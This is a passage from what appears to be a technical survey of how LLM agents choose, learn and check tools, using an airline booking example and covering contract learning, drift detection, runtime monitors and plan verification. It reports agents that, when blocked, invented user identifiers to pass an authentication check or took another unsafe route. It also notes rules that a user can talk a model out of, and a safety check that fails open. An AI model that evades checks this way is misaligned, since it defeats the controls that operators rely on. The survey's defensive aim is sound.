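The customer wanted a seat on Wednesday. If the system wrongly chooses cancellation, the later checks won't catch the mistake. The booking is 20 hours old and no flight has left, so every precondition holds, every call succeeds, and the trace looks like that of a correct run.

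Babu and Shukla measured how often this happens on 120 tasks with seven models. A version that always pursued the most likely goal completed the wrong one in 19.4% of all runs and in 46.8% of runs with ambiguous requests. When the system could ask questions, these rates fell to 2.5% and 2.1%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 80.1% to 97.0%. But it asked needless questions about 16.8% of the clear requests, and it still pursued a wrong goal on 5% of these, because a confident mistake passes both tests.

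With all 32 tools available, the models never completed a wrong goal, but they finished only 53.5% of the tasks. The filter may therefore create part of the problem that GIST-CMTF solves, because the core can't easily switch to another tool once the filter has hidden the rest. Opus 4.8 completed 97.5% of the tasks with all 32 tools, so the method helps weaker models most. Babu and Shukla recommend requiring stronger evidence of the goal before an agent sends or deletes something than before it reads something. An airline could simply require confirmation before every cancellation.

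### Avoiding tools that fail

Suppose two partner services can book a hotel and one has been down since noon. Their descriptions are almost identical, so the agent can't use similarity to choose between them. It has to learn which one works by calling them, and a call to one tells it nothing about the other. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who can learn about a slot machine only by playing it.

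Chen and Liao (2026), in *RATED*, first take the ten tools most similar to the request, then rank them by

score = 0.75 · similarity + 0.15 · reliability + 0.10 · prior

The prior comes from the catalogue, for example from the quality of the tool's documentation, and gives new tools a starting value. Reliability comes from experience:

reliability = θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x is the embedding of the request, and θ·x predicts from the tool's record how well the tool will do on it. The matrix A summarises the requests the tool has handled. The second term is a bonus for tools that have handled few similar requests, and α, set to 0.1, controls its size. After each call, the system multiplies the chosen tool's old evidence by 0.95 and adds the new result, 1 for a success and 0 for an error or a timeout. Evidence therefore loses half its weight after about 14 more uses of the tool, whereas the order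 of the evidence makes no difference under NARS's revision rule.

The weights limit how much experience can change a tool's score. If a tool's reliability falls from 1 to 0, its score drops by 0.15, the same as if its similarity had fallen by 0.20. A broken tool will therefore be outranked only by a tool that matches the request nearly as well.

Chen and Liao simulated an outage that disabled 30% of the tools that the test requests called for.

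| Method | Chose the right tool and it worked | Chose a broken tool |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM, an earlier retrieval system | 10.5% | 86.2% |
| RATED without feedback | 78.7% | 19.4% |
| RATED | 82.1% | 2.9% |
| Try up to three tools per request | 82.9% | 19.1% |
| Ban a tool after one failure | 80.2% | 1.9% |

Most of the fall from 86.2% to 2.9% comes from a better ranker, and feedback accounts for the part from 19.4% to 2.9%. Simple retries completed slightly more requests, so they may be enough where repeating a failed call is safe and uses few resources.

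The simulated outage never ended, which favours methods that permanently avoid a failed tool. RATED updates only the score of the tool it has just called, so a repaired service keeps its low score until RATED calls it again. It also counts any call without an error as a success, even if a departures database returns data that is four hours out of date.

### A planner or one call at a time

CMTF is a small planner that searches again after every call, whereas a classical planner returns the whole sequence and can use fuller contracts that include delete lists. A classical planner suits tasks with an exact goal, complete contracts and serious consequences if the calls run in the wrong order. For example, when the airline moves a family of five to another flight, it must hold the new seats before it releases the old ones. The host can also check the plan before the first call. If the order never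 varies, the developer can write the sequence into a single tool, so neither a planner nor the model has to work it out.

The model should choose its calls one at a time when the next step depends on the content of a result and nobody can list the possibilities in advance. For example, an emailed complaint may turn out to be about a refund, a lost bag or an injury. Many jobs need both methods. In this case, the model reads the email and settles the goal with the customer, then a planner puts the calls that change bookings in order.

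The traces usually show when a designer has chosen badly.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The planner finds no plan for a task that staff do every day | A contract lacks an effect | Correct the contract, and let the model work call by call meanwhile |
| The system makes a new plan after almost every call | Results decide the steps | Let the model work call by call |
| Plans work but skip a check that staff would make | The check isn't a precondition | Add it to the contract |
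| Calls fail because an identifier is missing | The model is guessing the order | Use a causal filter or a planner |
| The agent releases seats before it has new ones | Nothing enforces the order | Add a precondition and use a planner |
| The agent keeps searching for more tools | It splits the task badly, or common tools are missing from its menu | Keep the common tools loaded |

Repeated tool searches can cancel out the savings from a short tool list. In Arcade's tests with the coding agent Codex, Partee and colleagues found that sessions with one search typically used 28% less input than sessions with a fixed list of 100 tools, while those with three searches used 32% more.

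## Learning tool descriptions and keeping them current

Planners and causal filters need a contract for every tool, but most tools come without one. An airline's developers could write several hundred contracts by hand and revise them whenever a tool changes. The airline can also derive contracts from existing material, such as documentation and traces of earlier runs.

### What each kind of evidence can show

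Documentation records what the developers intended. It may include rules that the software doesn't enforce, such as the airline's 24-hour limit. But it may be out of date, and it usually describes results for a human reader, not for the next tool in a chain.

If a call succeeds when some fact is false, that fact isn't a precondition of the tool. Comparing the states before and after the call in the trace also shows what the call changed. But the trace doesn't show which of the true facts mattered. If every customer so far has paid by card, the traces look the same whether or not the tool requires a card.

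A failed call is less informative. It proves only that at least one of the facts missing at the time is a precondition, as Aineto and Scala (2024) point out in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*. If a call fails on a booking that is already cancelled and was paid for with a voucher, either could be the reason. When a run of several calls ends in a failure, a correct contract must allow all the earlier calls and forbid the one that failed. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), language models use such runs to repair faulty contracts.

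### Drafting contracts with a language model

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, have a language model write the contracts that their causal filter needs. The method has four steps.

1. Software collects the evidence about a tool into an evidence view. The smallest view is the tool's name. Larger ones add its description, its schema and short documentation, and the hybrid view combines documentation with traces.

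2. A language model reads the view and writes a contract, which lists what the tool requires, what it produces, a risk label and, optionally, a cost.

3. Normalisation maps the model's wording to a fixed vocabulary. The filter links tools only when their variables match exactly, so "event identifier" and "ID of the event" have to become the same variable.

4. Validation removes duplicates, checks every variable and risk label against the permitted ones, and rejects malformed contracts or marks them invalid.

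Babu and Iyer compared the results with correct contracts for 100 invented tools. The table gives F1 scores for preconditions and effects. F1 combines the share of predicted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

| Evidence | Preconditions | Effects | Correct risk label | Whole contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% | 43% |
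| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% | 44% |
| The same, plus schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% | 54% |
| The same, plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% | 51% |
| Documentation and traces (Claude Opus 4.8 only) | 1.00 | 0.98 | – | 77% |

The first four rows are averages over several models and the last row is for one of the strongest models, so the table exaggerates what traces add. Preconditions are easy to read off a schema because it lists the required inputs, such as an event identifier. The effects that models inferred became less accurate as the models read more. For example, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, while the benchmark's label was a specific event identifier, which the next tool needs. Both descriptions are reasonable, but only the second lets the filter continue. A trace resolves this ambiguity because the identifier appears in the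 state after the call.

Errors in a contract can cause over-filtering, which hides a tool that the task needs, or under-filtering, which shows tools that the task doesn't need. Suppose the contract for the airline's hours tool omits that the tool produces a booking's age. The filter then finds no path to a cancellation and shows the core no tools. If a contract wrongly describes the hotel tool as cancelling flights, the filter may show that tool instead. With contracts that Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, the filter showed the right next tool in 84.1% of 283 steps, no tool in 7.8% and a wrong one in the rest. With traces, it showed the right tool every time.

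In full runs of the filter's 102 benchmark tasks, four models completed 98.0% with learned contracts and 99.0% with hand-written ones. The difference is about four of 408 runs, all by Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the models were shown all 100 tools, they completed 77.5% and used 26,172 tokens per task, compared to 2,528 with learned contracts.

These results show that a model can recover a tidy set of contracts, but real tools are messier. A predefined vocabulary covered everything the tasks needed. Most of the traces came from correct runs of tasks in the same benchmark, so they showed exactly the changes the filter would later depend on. Traces from a working airline would be noisier and might miss rare side effects. Babu and Iyer recommend human review for tools that send, delete or share things. The risk labels need it most, since on average a third of them were wrong even with full documentation.

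### Learning only what the traces prove

Safe Action Model (SAM) learning, the algorithm in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021), needs only successful calls, with the full state before and after each one. It uses no documentation or language model. For every tool, it does the following:

1. It takes every fact that was true before the first successful call as a precondition, and starts with no effects.

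2. For each later successful call, it deletes the preconditions that were false beforehand.

3. For every call, including the first, it records each fact that became true as an effect.

Negative facts count too, so "no seat chosen" is a fact like any other. If s₁, …, sₙ are the states before the calls and s₁′, …, sₙ′ the states after them, the learned contract is

preconditions = s₁ ∩ s₂ ∩ … ∩ sₙ

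effects = (s₁′ \ s₁) ∪ (s₂′ \ s₂) ∪ … ∪ (sₙ′ \ sₙ)

Suppose the airline's cancel tool really needs only an active booking. It cancels the booking and releases any seat the customer has chosen. The log contains three successful calls.

| Fact before the call | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Learned precondition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unflown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
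| Under 24 hours old | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No seat chosen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid by card | Yes | No | Yes | Deleted after call 2 |
| Airline's own ticket | Yes | Yes | No | Deleted after call 3 |

Each call turned an active booking into a cancelled one and changed nothing else, so the algorithm records only that effect. The learned contract has three preconditions that the tool doesn't need, and it omits the release of the seat.

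Even so, the contract is safe by Juba and colleagues' definition, which means that whenever it allows a call, the real tool accepts the call and produces exactly the predicted state. A real precondition was true before every successful call, so the algorithm never deletes it. The contract can miss an effect only if that effect was already true before every logged call, in which case it is still listed as a precondition. Here the contract doesn't predict that the tool releases seats, but it also forbids the call for anyone who has chosen a seat. A fourth call, on a booking with a chosen seat, would correct both mistakes.

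A safe contract can rule out calls that would succeed. Until that fourth call, the airline's planner can't cancel a booking with a chosen seat, although the tool would do it. Juba and colleagues prove that no contract certain to be safe, given the same traces, could allow more. Many other learning methods guarantee only a contract consistent with the traces. This is a much weaker guarantee, because a contract with no preconditions is consistent with every successful call.

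The algorithm kept the conditions "under 24 hours old" and "unflown" only because the staff followed the airline's policy. If the log included even one cancellation of a 30-hour-old booking, the algorithm would delete the age limit, and the contract would still count as safe. As with NARS, the developer has to add policy rules by hand, and here must also stop the algorithm from deleting them.

### Where the guarantee stops

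The guarantee holds only if the traces record every relevant fact. If a partner airline's system was online during every logged call, but no field records this, the algorithm can't list it as a precondition. The tool must also be deterministic, and its preconditions must be a simple list joined by "and".

The guarantee fails when a tool's conditions are joined by "or". Suppose the tool accepts a booking if it is under 24 hours old or if the airline has cancelled the flight. The log has a new booking on a normal flight and a week-old booking on a cancelled flight. The first call removes the cancellation condition from the contract and the second removes the age condition, so the contract would allow a week-old booking on a normal flight, which the tool rejects. To fix this, Juba and colleagues treat each possible "or" combination as a single fact, which requires many more traces.

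They also bound the number of runs needed. Let N be the number of ways to apply the recorded kinds of fact to the tools' arguments, added up over all tools. The bound is

m ≥ (2 ln 3 · N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With this many runs, the learned contracts will, with probability at least 1 − δ, be too cautious for at most a share ε of future solvable tasks. For one cancel tool with six facts, N is 6, and setting both ε and δ to 5% gives 324 runs. For 13 tools with 50 facts each, N is 650, and the same settings give about 28,600 runs. The number of runs grows in proportion to N and doesn't depend on the number of bookings.

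This bound is for the worst case. On twelve standard planning problems, the algorithm learned the exact contracts from one or two runs. An airline's log may be less varied than those runs. The bound also assumes that future tasks resemble the logged ones, so if the airline starts selling group bookings, the contracts may be too cautious for many of them.

Effects that depend on a condition are much harder to learn. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type. They prove that any algorithm guaranteed to return a safe contract needs at least

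m ≥ Ω((1/ε) · (|F| · |A| · (|F|/3n)ⁿ + log(1/δ)))

runs to reach the same level of usefulness. F is the set of facts, A is the set of tools, n is the largest number of facts in a condition, and Ω means "up to a constant factor". The number is exponential in n because a safe algorithm has to suspect every combination of facts until a trace clears it. With 50 facts there are 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and over two million sets of five. Mordoch and colleagues' own algorithm comes close to this minimum, but it is practical only if a person sets a small limit on n in advance.

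Another extension, *An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (Juba and Stern, 2022), covers tools with random effects. It derives preconditions in the same way and estimates a probability for each effect. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) covers amounts, which an airline would need for refunds. If refunds of €40 and €300 have both worked and the tool's limits are simple thresholds, €150 must work too, but €301 might not.

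Failed calls can show how much remains to be learned. Aineto and Scala keep a cautious contract and an optimistic one that includes only the preconditions that failures have proved necessary. After the three cancellations, the cautious contract has four preconditions and the optimistic one has none. If a test call then fails on a booking that is already cancelled but meets the other three conditions, "active" must be a real precondition. A tester can use the remaining differences to choose what to try next, for example a test booking with a chosen seat, until the two contracts agree and there is nothing left to learn.

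### Combining the two methods

| | Contract2Tool | SAM learning |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None | Never wrong about the tool, if the assumptions hold |
| Typical mistake | A missing or mislabelled effect | A ban on calls that would work |
| Data | Anything from a name to traces | Successful calls with complete states |
| New tool with no history | Drafts a contract | Can't produce one |
| Policy rules | Possible, if the documentation has them | Only if every logged call obeyed them |

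An airline can start from a model's draft and check it against its own traces. If the draft requires a fact that was false before a successful call, either the draft is wrong about the software or the call broke a policy, and a person should decide which. If a trace shows a change that the draft omits, the airline should add that change to the draft as an effect. For tools that can do serious harm, the host should enforce the cautious contract until somebody has tested the extra calls that the draft would allow.

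### Detecting that a tool has changed

A correct contract can suddenly become wrong. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) studied the public registry of Model Context Protocol servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or address between versions. In 40.6% of them, at least one change was silent, meaning the server kept its identifiers while its description or destination changed. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't be used to detect changes to the tools themselves.

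Most entries are stable over shorter periods. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, but only 3.3% of descriptions did. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past caught only about a fifth of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description, rechecking the description whenever the hash changes, and occasionally checking the whole catalogue.

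A host can hash its tools' names, descriptions and schemas in the same way. Ordinary validation also catches many interface changes. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested renamed arguments, outdated examples and extra tools, and found that a validator could detect all but 2 of the 67 resulting failures on the main model. But neither check detects when a tool starts to behave differently while its definition stays the same. Agents are also bad at noticing this. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which they flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

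*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) detects changes in a tool's behaviour by replaying test calls. The host records the tool's answers to a set of calls when it first admits the tool. Later it repeats some of those calls and compares the answers, ignoring fields that always vary, such as timestamps. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 real tools changed their answers although their version numbers stayed the same. None of the seven showed signs of malice; three were weather tools with legitimate new content, and three formatted their error messages differently after a reinstallation.

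If a change affects a share φ of possible inputs, the chance that at least one of m random test calls exposes it is

1 − (1 − φ)ᵐ

The check needs 45 test calls to have a 90% chance of detecting a change that affects one input in 20. It always misses changes that no test call can reach. In a trial with 16 agent tasks, deliberately altered tools gave wrong values in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the altered behaviour. The benchmark counted every task as a success both with and without the check, so a stable success rate is poor evidence that the tools still work.

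Test calls must not do damage, so Chen and colleagues restrict them to read-only tools and sandboxes. The airline can replay look-ups on a test booking, but it should test cancellations in a copy of the database. On the live system, the host can detect problems by comparing the state after each real cancellation with the state the contract predicts. An unexpected change, a missing effect or a rejected call that met every precondition means something is wrong.

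Suppose the cancel tool stops accepting partner tickets. Call 3 proved that the tool didn't need one of the airline's own tickets, but now a call with a partner ticket fails even though it meets all the preconditions. No single contract of the form SAM learning uses can fit both results. Aineto and Scala call this a collapse, and it means either that the data are noisy or that the tool doesn't fit the assumed form. If the call still fails on a test booking in the same state as the original one, the tool has most likely changed.

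A tool that becomes more permissive causes no such contradiction, because a cautious contract never allows the calls that would reveal the change. Missing the change is harmless, but the airline may keep refusing requests that the tool could now handle.

### When to discard old evidence

Averaging works well for a tool that is unreliable but stable, and poorly for one whose behaviour has changed. Under NARS's revision rule, for instance, a tool with 900 successes in 1,000 uses would have to fail 800 times in a row before its expectation fell to 0.50.

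Old traces do even more harm in SAM learning because it never restores a precondition it has deleted. Call 3 deleted "airline's own ticket" from the list, and the condition stays deleted even though every successful call since the update has involved one of the airline's own tickets. The algorithm has to start again from the first successful call after the change. Similarly, an effect that no longer occurs stays in the contract until somebody clears it.

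The host therefore needs a rule for when to start again. If failures are independent, a tool that normally works nine times in ten would fail five times in a row by chance in only about one in 100,000 sets of five calls. That is rare enough to stop and investigate. An outage produces the same run of failures, though, so the host should archive the old evidence instead of deleting it.

| What the host observes | Likely cause | What to do with the old evidence |
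|---|---|---|
| Timeouts scattered over the whole record | An unreliable service | Keep it and average |
| Nothing but connection errors since noon | An outage | Set it aside, and restore it when the service returns |
| A new definition, but the same answers to test calls | Probably new wording | Keep it, and run more test calls |
| Repeated rejection of a test call that used to work | A changed tool | Archive it, and relearn from calls since the change |

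Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, use the old description of a changed system to choose a few targeted tests, so relearning doesn't have to begin with an empty log. The work is proportional to the size of the change, and in their experiments it was much less than learning everything again. Their method assumes a deterministic system with fully visible states, as SAM learning does. For the cancel tool, the tests might be one partner ticket, one voucher payment and one booking with a chosen seat. Until the tests are complete, the airline can leave its look-up tool running and send cancellations to its staff. The airline's 24-hour policy stays in force throughout.

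## Checking plans and calls before they run

An accurate contract for the cancel tool prevents bad calls only if software checks the core's calls against it. A runtime monitor does this just before each call and can block the call. Static verification proves properties of a whole plan before any of it runs. Many systems use neither method for some of their rules and only tell the model to follow them.

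### Three levels of assurance

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They found 496 places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. They sorted the 5,017 constraints around these places by how strongly the program enforces them. The table applies their three levels of enforcement to the airline's 24-hour rule.

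| Level | The 24-hour rule at this level | What can break it | Share of constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The policy text tells the core not to cancel older bookings | A mistake by the model, or a message that talks it round | 21.9% |
| Code-checked | The host reads the booking time and blocks the call | A bug in the check, or false data | 70.5% |
| Capability-bound | The agent has no cancel tool, and staff handle cancellations | Nothing the core writes | 7.6% |

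Developers often leave a rule in the prompt that a few lines of code could check. Weng and colleagues counted 268 such rules about the form of a reply, in 27 of the 40 systems they examined. In TradingAgents, a stock-trading agent, the prompt limits the model to eight market indicators and requires their exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

The number of checks is also a poor measure of protection. To judge whether the checks were the right ones, the researchers had an AI agent list the constraints each place needed, using a description of the job but not the code. People then reviewed the lists. In 82% of the places, code checked something both before and after the model call, but only 5.3% met every constraint on their list, and the typical place met a third. Code usually tested whether a reply could be parsed, and less often whether the action in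 it was one the program had offered.

These lists describe an ideal, and most of the omissions were harmless. Of the 1,697 omissions, 114 lay on a path by which a bad reply could do damage. Weng and colleagues traced these 114 to 60 weaknesses and triggered 38 of them. Small code changes stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases, but 15 of the fixes were incomplete.

A common mistake is to allow a call when the check on it can't be completed. Gemini CLI has an optional safety feature that asks a model whether a proposed call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code allows the call. Five of the six paths through this function end in approval. Two later guards would block the call if they received an error, but the function has already turned the error into an approval. The airline's host should treat a missing answer as a refusal.

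### Testing each call against its contract

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a host that applies contracts before and after every call. Each contract has the form of a Hoare triple, with a precondition P and a postcondition Q. The host also keeps a trusted state S, a list of facts, each with a name, a value and a type. In the airline's case, one entry might be the booking time, 20:00 on 11 May, stored as a time. Each call goes through four steps.

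1. Precondition test. A search ranks the tools that suit the current step and gives each a probability p(t). The host removes every tool whose precondition is false in S and rescales the rest:

   p*(t) = p(t) · 1[S ⊨ Pₜ] / Σᵤ p(u) · 1[S ⊨ Pᵤ]

   Here 1[S ⊨ Pₜ] is 1 if S satisfies the precondition of tool t and 0 if it doesn't.

2. Execution. The host draws a tool at random from the new probabilities and runs it.

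3. Postcondition test. The host checks the return for the right structure, sensible values and consistency with S.

4. State update. If the return passes, the host adds it to S and shows it to the core. If it fails, the host discards it and leaves S unchanged.

Suppose the search gives the cancel tool a probability of 0.6, the reservation look-up 0.3 and the itinerary email 0.1, and S contains only a reservation code. The cancel tool is ruled out because S has no booking age or flight status. The look-up then rises to 0.75 and the email to 0.25. If the host draws at random, one time in four it sends the customer an itinerary they don't need. That does little harm, but for tools that change bookings, the host should take the best match instead.

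Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate with four models on two benchmarks. On MCP-Universe, which uses real Model Context Protocol servers, GPT-5.2 completed an average of 57.0% of tasks across three areas with ToolGate, compared with 51.5% with the best rival method and 36.0% with an ordinary loop of reasoning and tool calls. Some of the differences amount to very few tasks. In repository management, GPT-5.2 completed 15 of 33 tasks with ToolGate and 13 with the best rival. The paper's conclusion also describes ToolGate as a method for evaluating models, which doesn't match the rest of the text, so the results need an independent repeat.

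The host rejected 29.4% of all attempted calls, 17.6% before execution and 11.8% after. The most common reasons were invented values, such as a made-up identifier, and empty returns. Removing the precondition test lowered GPT-5.2's average from 57.0% to 52.5%. Removing only the postcondition test lowered it to 46.2%, and removing both lowered it to 37.6%. A developer with time to write only half of each contract should therefore consider starting with the postconditions, at least for tools that only fetch information.

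The last step can leave S wrong when a tool changes something. If the cancel tool cancels the booking but returns a garbled confirmation, ToolGate discards the confirmation and S still lists the booking as active. The core may then tell the customer that nothing has happened. The host should look up the booking, as it would after a timeout, and correct S from the database.

### Calls that assume something false

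ToolGate needs a contract for every tool. For coding agents, software can often work out the preconditions from the call itself. The command `python reproduce.py` assumes that a file of that name exists in the current folder, and `from dvc import DVC` assumes that the package dvc contains something called DVC. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, call it hallucinated tool use when such an assumption is false. If φ(a) is the set of assumptions behind an action a, and s is the state of the workspace, the false ones are

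H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : p is false in s}

and the call is faulty if this set has any members.

Shan and colleagues first measured how common faulty calls are. In 4,398 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, they confirmed that 9,595 of 120,801 calls, or about 8%, were faulty. These calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Over 85% involved a missing file or folder, or a missing Python module or name. Recovering from one typically took an agent three more steps and 22,400 tokens.

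StateMirror extracts the assumptions from a proposed command and any script it would run, then checks them in the workspace without changing anything. If it can't determine whether an assumption holds, it lets the call through. In one of its examples, an agent proposes `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200`, intending to search lines 100 to 1200. The second argument should be a file name, so StateMirror looks for a file called "100", finds none and warns the agent.

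On 2,508 commands labelled by experts, StateMirror caught 1,011 of the 1,401 faulty ones (a recall of 0.722) and raised 64 false alarms (a precision of 0.940). The best of three language models used as judges caught 749 and raised 330 false alarms. StateMirror took a median of 1.5 milliseconds and used no tokens, while the judges took 14 to 18 seconds. Most of its misses were assumptions it never extracted, such as those hidden in a command's options. Its recall fell to 0.532 on faulty calls from successful runs, mainly because many of those errors depended on objects and files that existed only while the program ran.

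Shan and colleagues then took 79 tasks in which StateMirror had found a faulty call and ran them live, letting it block such calls. The agent used 15.8% less time and 11.8% fewer tokens, but it solved 48 of the 79 tasks both with and without the blocking. These tasks came from 475 runs, so the average saving over all runs would be much smaller. This makes sense, because nearly every command that StateMirror blocks would have failed anyway, so the benefit is speed. The airline's forbidden cancellations are different, because the cancel tool would carry them out without an error.

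### How blocking can strand an agent

A monitor that checks one call at a time can also allow the first step of a plan and then block the next, and no improvement to the contracts would prevent this. Suppose a customer wants to fly to Rome instead of Madrid. The airline doesn't allow a change of destination, so the agent has to cancel the trip and book a new one. The monitor allows the cancellation because the booking is 20 hours old and no flight has flown. The customer then wants to pay for the new trip with four gift cards. The airline, like the benchmark airline in τ²-bench, accepts at most three per booking, so the monitor blocks the call. The customer is left without a trip, although the agent has broken no rule.

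If the airline added a rule that a new booking must follow the cancellation in an exchange, a monitor couldn't enforce it by blocking calls, because the agent would break the rule by failing to make one. By the time the rule is clearly broken, the agent has already cancelled the old booking.

A blocked agent may also look for a way round the check. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call the resulting loss the verifier tax in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies. They take the term from an experiment on τ-bench. The checks blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up user identifiers to pass the authentication check, and others found a different unsafe route to the same goal.

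Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which avoided such a large loss by forcing the model to write a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The 5% figure comes from a single study, and the reviewers give seven of the field's nine main findings, including this one, their lowest certainty rating.

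The review divides the field into three stages. Specification turns requirements into a formal statement, verification checks whether a plan satisfies it, and enforcement acts when a plan or call doesn't. ToolGate and StateMirror belong to runtime monitoring, a class of enforcement. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) covers all three stages. The review's 38 studies include none of these systems, but its classes fit them well.

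| System | Specification | Verification before the run | Enforcement during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolGate | Tool contracts | None | Checks before and after each call |
| StateMirror | Assumptions extracted from each call | None | Check before each call |
| Soteria | Tool contracts and policy rules in logic | Proof about the whole plan | Checks before and after each call |

Soteria's proofs fall under theorem proving, one of the review's classes of verification. The others are model checking (which explores the states a system can reach), static analysis of workflows and code, and judgement by a language model. A language model's judgement offers no guarantee, because a model that produces an unsafe plan may also approve it.

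### Checking a whole plan

Soteria starts from the airline's policy and its tool definitions. A language model drafts a contract for each tool and a set of policy rules in logic, and people check and correct them. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. For each request, a model writes a plan in a small programming language, and software tries to prove that the plan is safe before the agent calls any tool.

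The plan is a graph. Each node is a stage of the work, and each arrow leads to the next stage and may involve a tool call. An arrow can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may follow it. He and colleagues use the cancellation of a booking as their example. In simplified form, the model's first plan is:

```
LOOKUP:       booking = look_up(code)              -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hours = hours_since(booking.time)    -> CHECK_RULES
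CHECK_RULES:  if hours <= 24                       -> DO_CANCEL
              else                                 -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel(code)                         -> DONE
```

The plan can end only at DONE or NOT_PERMITTED. It looks reasonable, but it never checks whether a flight has flown.

To examine it, Soteria writes a formula, Σ(s), for what must be true at each stage s for every possible booking. After the look-up, Σ includes the look-up tool's postcondition. After the guard in CHECK_RULES, it also includes "hours is at most 24" on one branch and "hours is more than 24" on the other. Soteria passes the resulting questions to Dafny, a program that tries to prove statements about code for all possible inputs. There are three kinds of check.

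**Tool contracts.** What the plan knows at a stage, together with the guard, must imply the tool's precondition:

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v)

Here g is the guard, a is the tool and v stands for its arguments. If the cancel tool requires the code of an existing reservation, the plan passes because the look-up has already returned a reservation for that code.

**Progress.** The plan must never get stuck. Every stage must be reachable, and at every stage with guards g₁ to gₙ, at least one must be true:

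Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

The example passes, since any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have met neither condition, and Soteria would have rejected the plan.

**Policy.** Every possible run of the plan must satisfy every rule. The rule about flown flights is

∀c ∈ Cancel ∃d ∈ FlownCheck: d ≺ c ∧ code(d) = code(c) ∧ result(d) = not flown

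The rule requires every cancellation to come after a check on the same reservation that found no flight has flown. For the proof, Soteria keeps an imaginary log of every call that a rule mentions, with its position, arguments and result. The rule then becomes a statement about the log that must be true wherever the plan can end.

The example fails here because the rule requires a flown-status check before any cancellation, and on the path to DONE the log contains one cancellation and no such check. Dafny reports the failure, and Soteria reports to the model which rule the plan breaks. To fix the plan, the model must add both the missing call to the flight-status tool and a guard that ends at NOT_PERMITTED when a flight has flown. Without the guard, the plan would cancel regardless of the tool's answer, and some runs would still break the rule.

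The same method works for the trip to Rome. If the airline has a rule that a booking must follow the cancellation, a plan that cancels first and then stops because of the gift cards has a path that breaks the rule. The model has to write a plan that checks the payment before it cancels anything. Without the rule, the plan that strands the traveller would pass, because NOT_PERMITTED counts as a proper ending and the progress check only requires the plan to reach one.

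The model has eight attempts to correct a plan. It can also reuse smaller plans that Soteria has already verified, such as one for cancellations and one for refunds. The proof of the larger plan treats each smaller plan as a tool with a contract. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, this raised the share of plans that passed every check from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

### When the agent leaves the plan

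A proof about a plan applies only to runs that follow the plan, but a language model may not follow it. Soteria therefore adds a monitor that runs before each call. It checks the tool's precondition, adds the proposed call to the log of real calls and tests whether the updated log would break any rule. The monitor needs no theorem prover because it tests actual values, and its checks take almost no time.

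Suppose the agent tries to cancel right after the look-up. The monitor blocks the call and returns a message that a flown-status check on the same reservation must come first. Soteria also shows the agent the plan as a flowchart of the remaining steps, which it shortens as results arrive. The agent runs the missing check, gets the answer "not flown", and cancels. If the plan offers no alternative after a block, the agent uses its own reasoning.

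The agent may make calls that aren't in the plan as long as they don't break a rule. If the customer also asks about a second booking, for example, the agent can look it up. A stricter mode allows only the calls in a fully verified plan, so it would block that lookup. The stricter mode makes sense for large refunds, but in ordinary customer service it would block many harmless requests.

Soteria responds more strictly to a failed postcondition than ToolGate does. If the cancel tool reports success but returns a booking that is still active, Soteria stops the run, because the contract is wrong and the proof relied on it. Stopping doesn't repair the booking either, so someone still has to check it.

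### What the tests show

He and colleagues tried Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 longer jobs with files and documents from the Toolathlon benchmark. They used four models, all of which now have stronger successors, and compared Soteria with four alternatives. One relied only on the policy in the prompt. NeMo Guardrails has a language model judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC) check calls against formal rules. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models. Success means the agent completed the task without breaking a rule. Conformance is the share of tasks in which it broke no rule, whether or not it completed the task.

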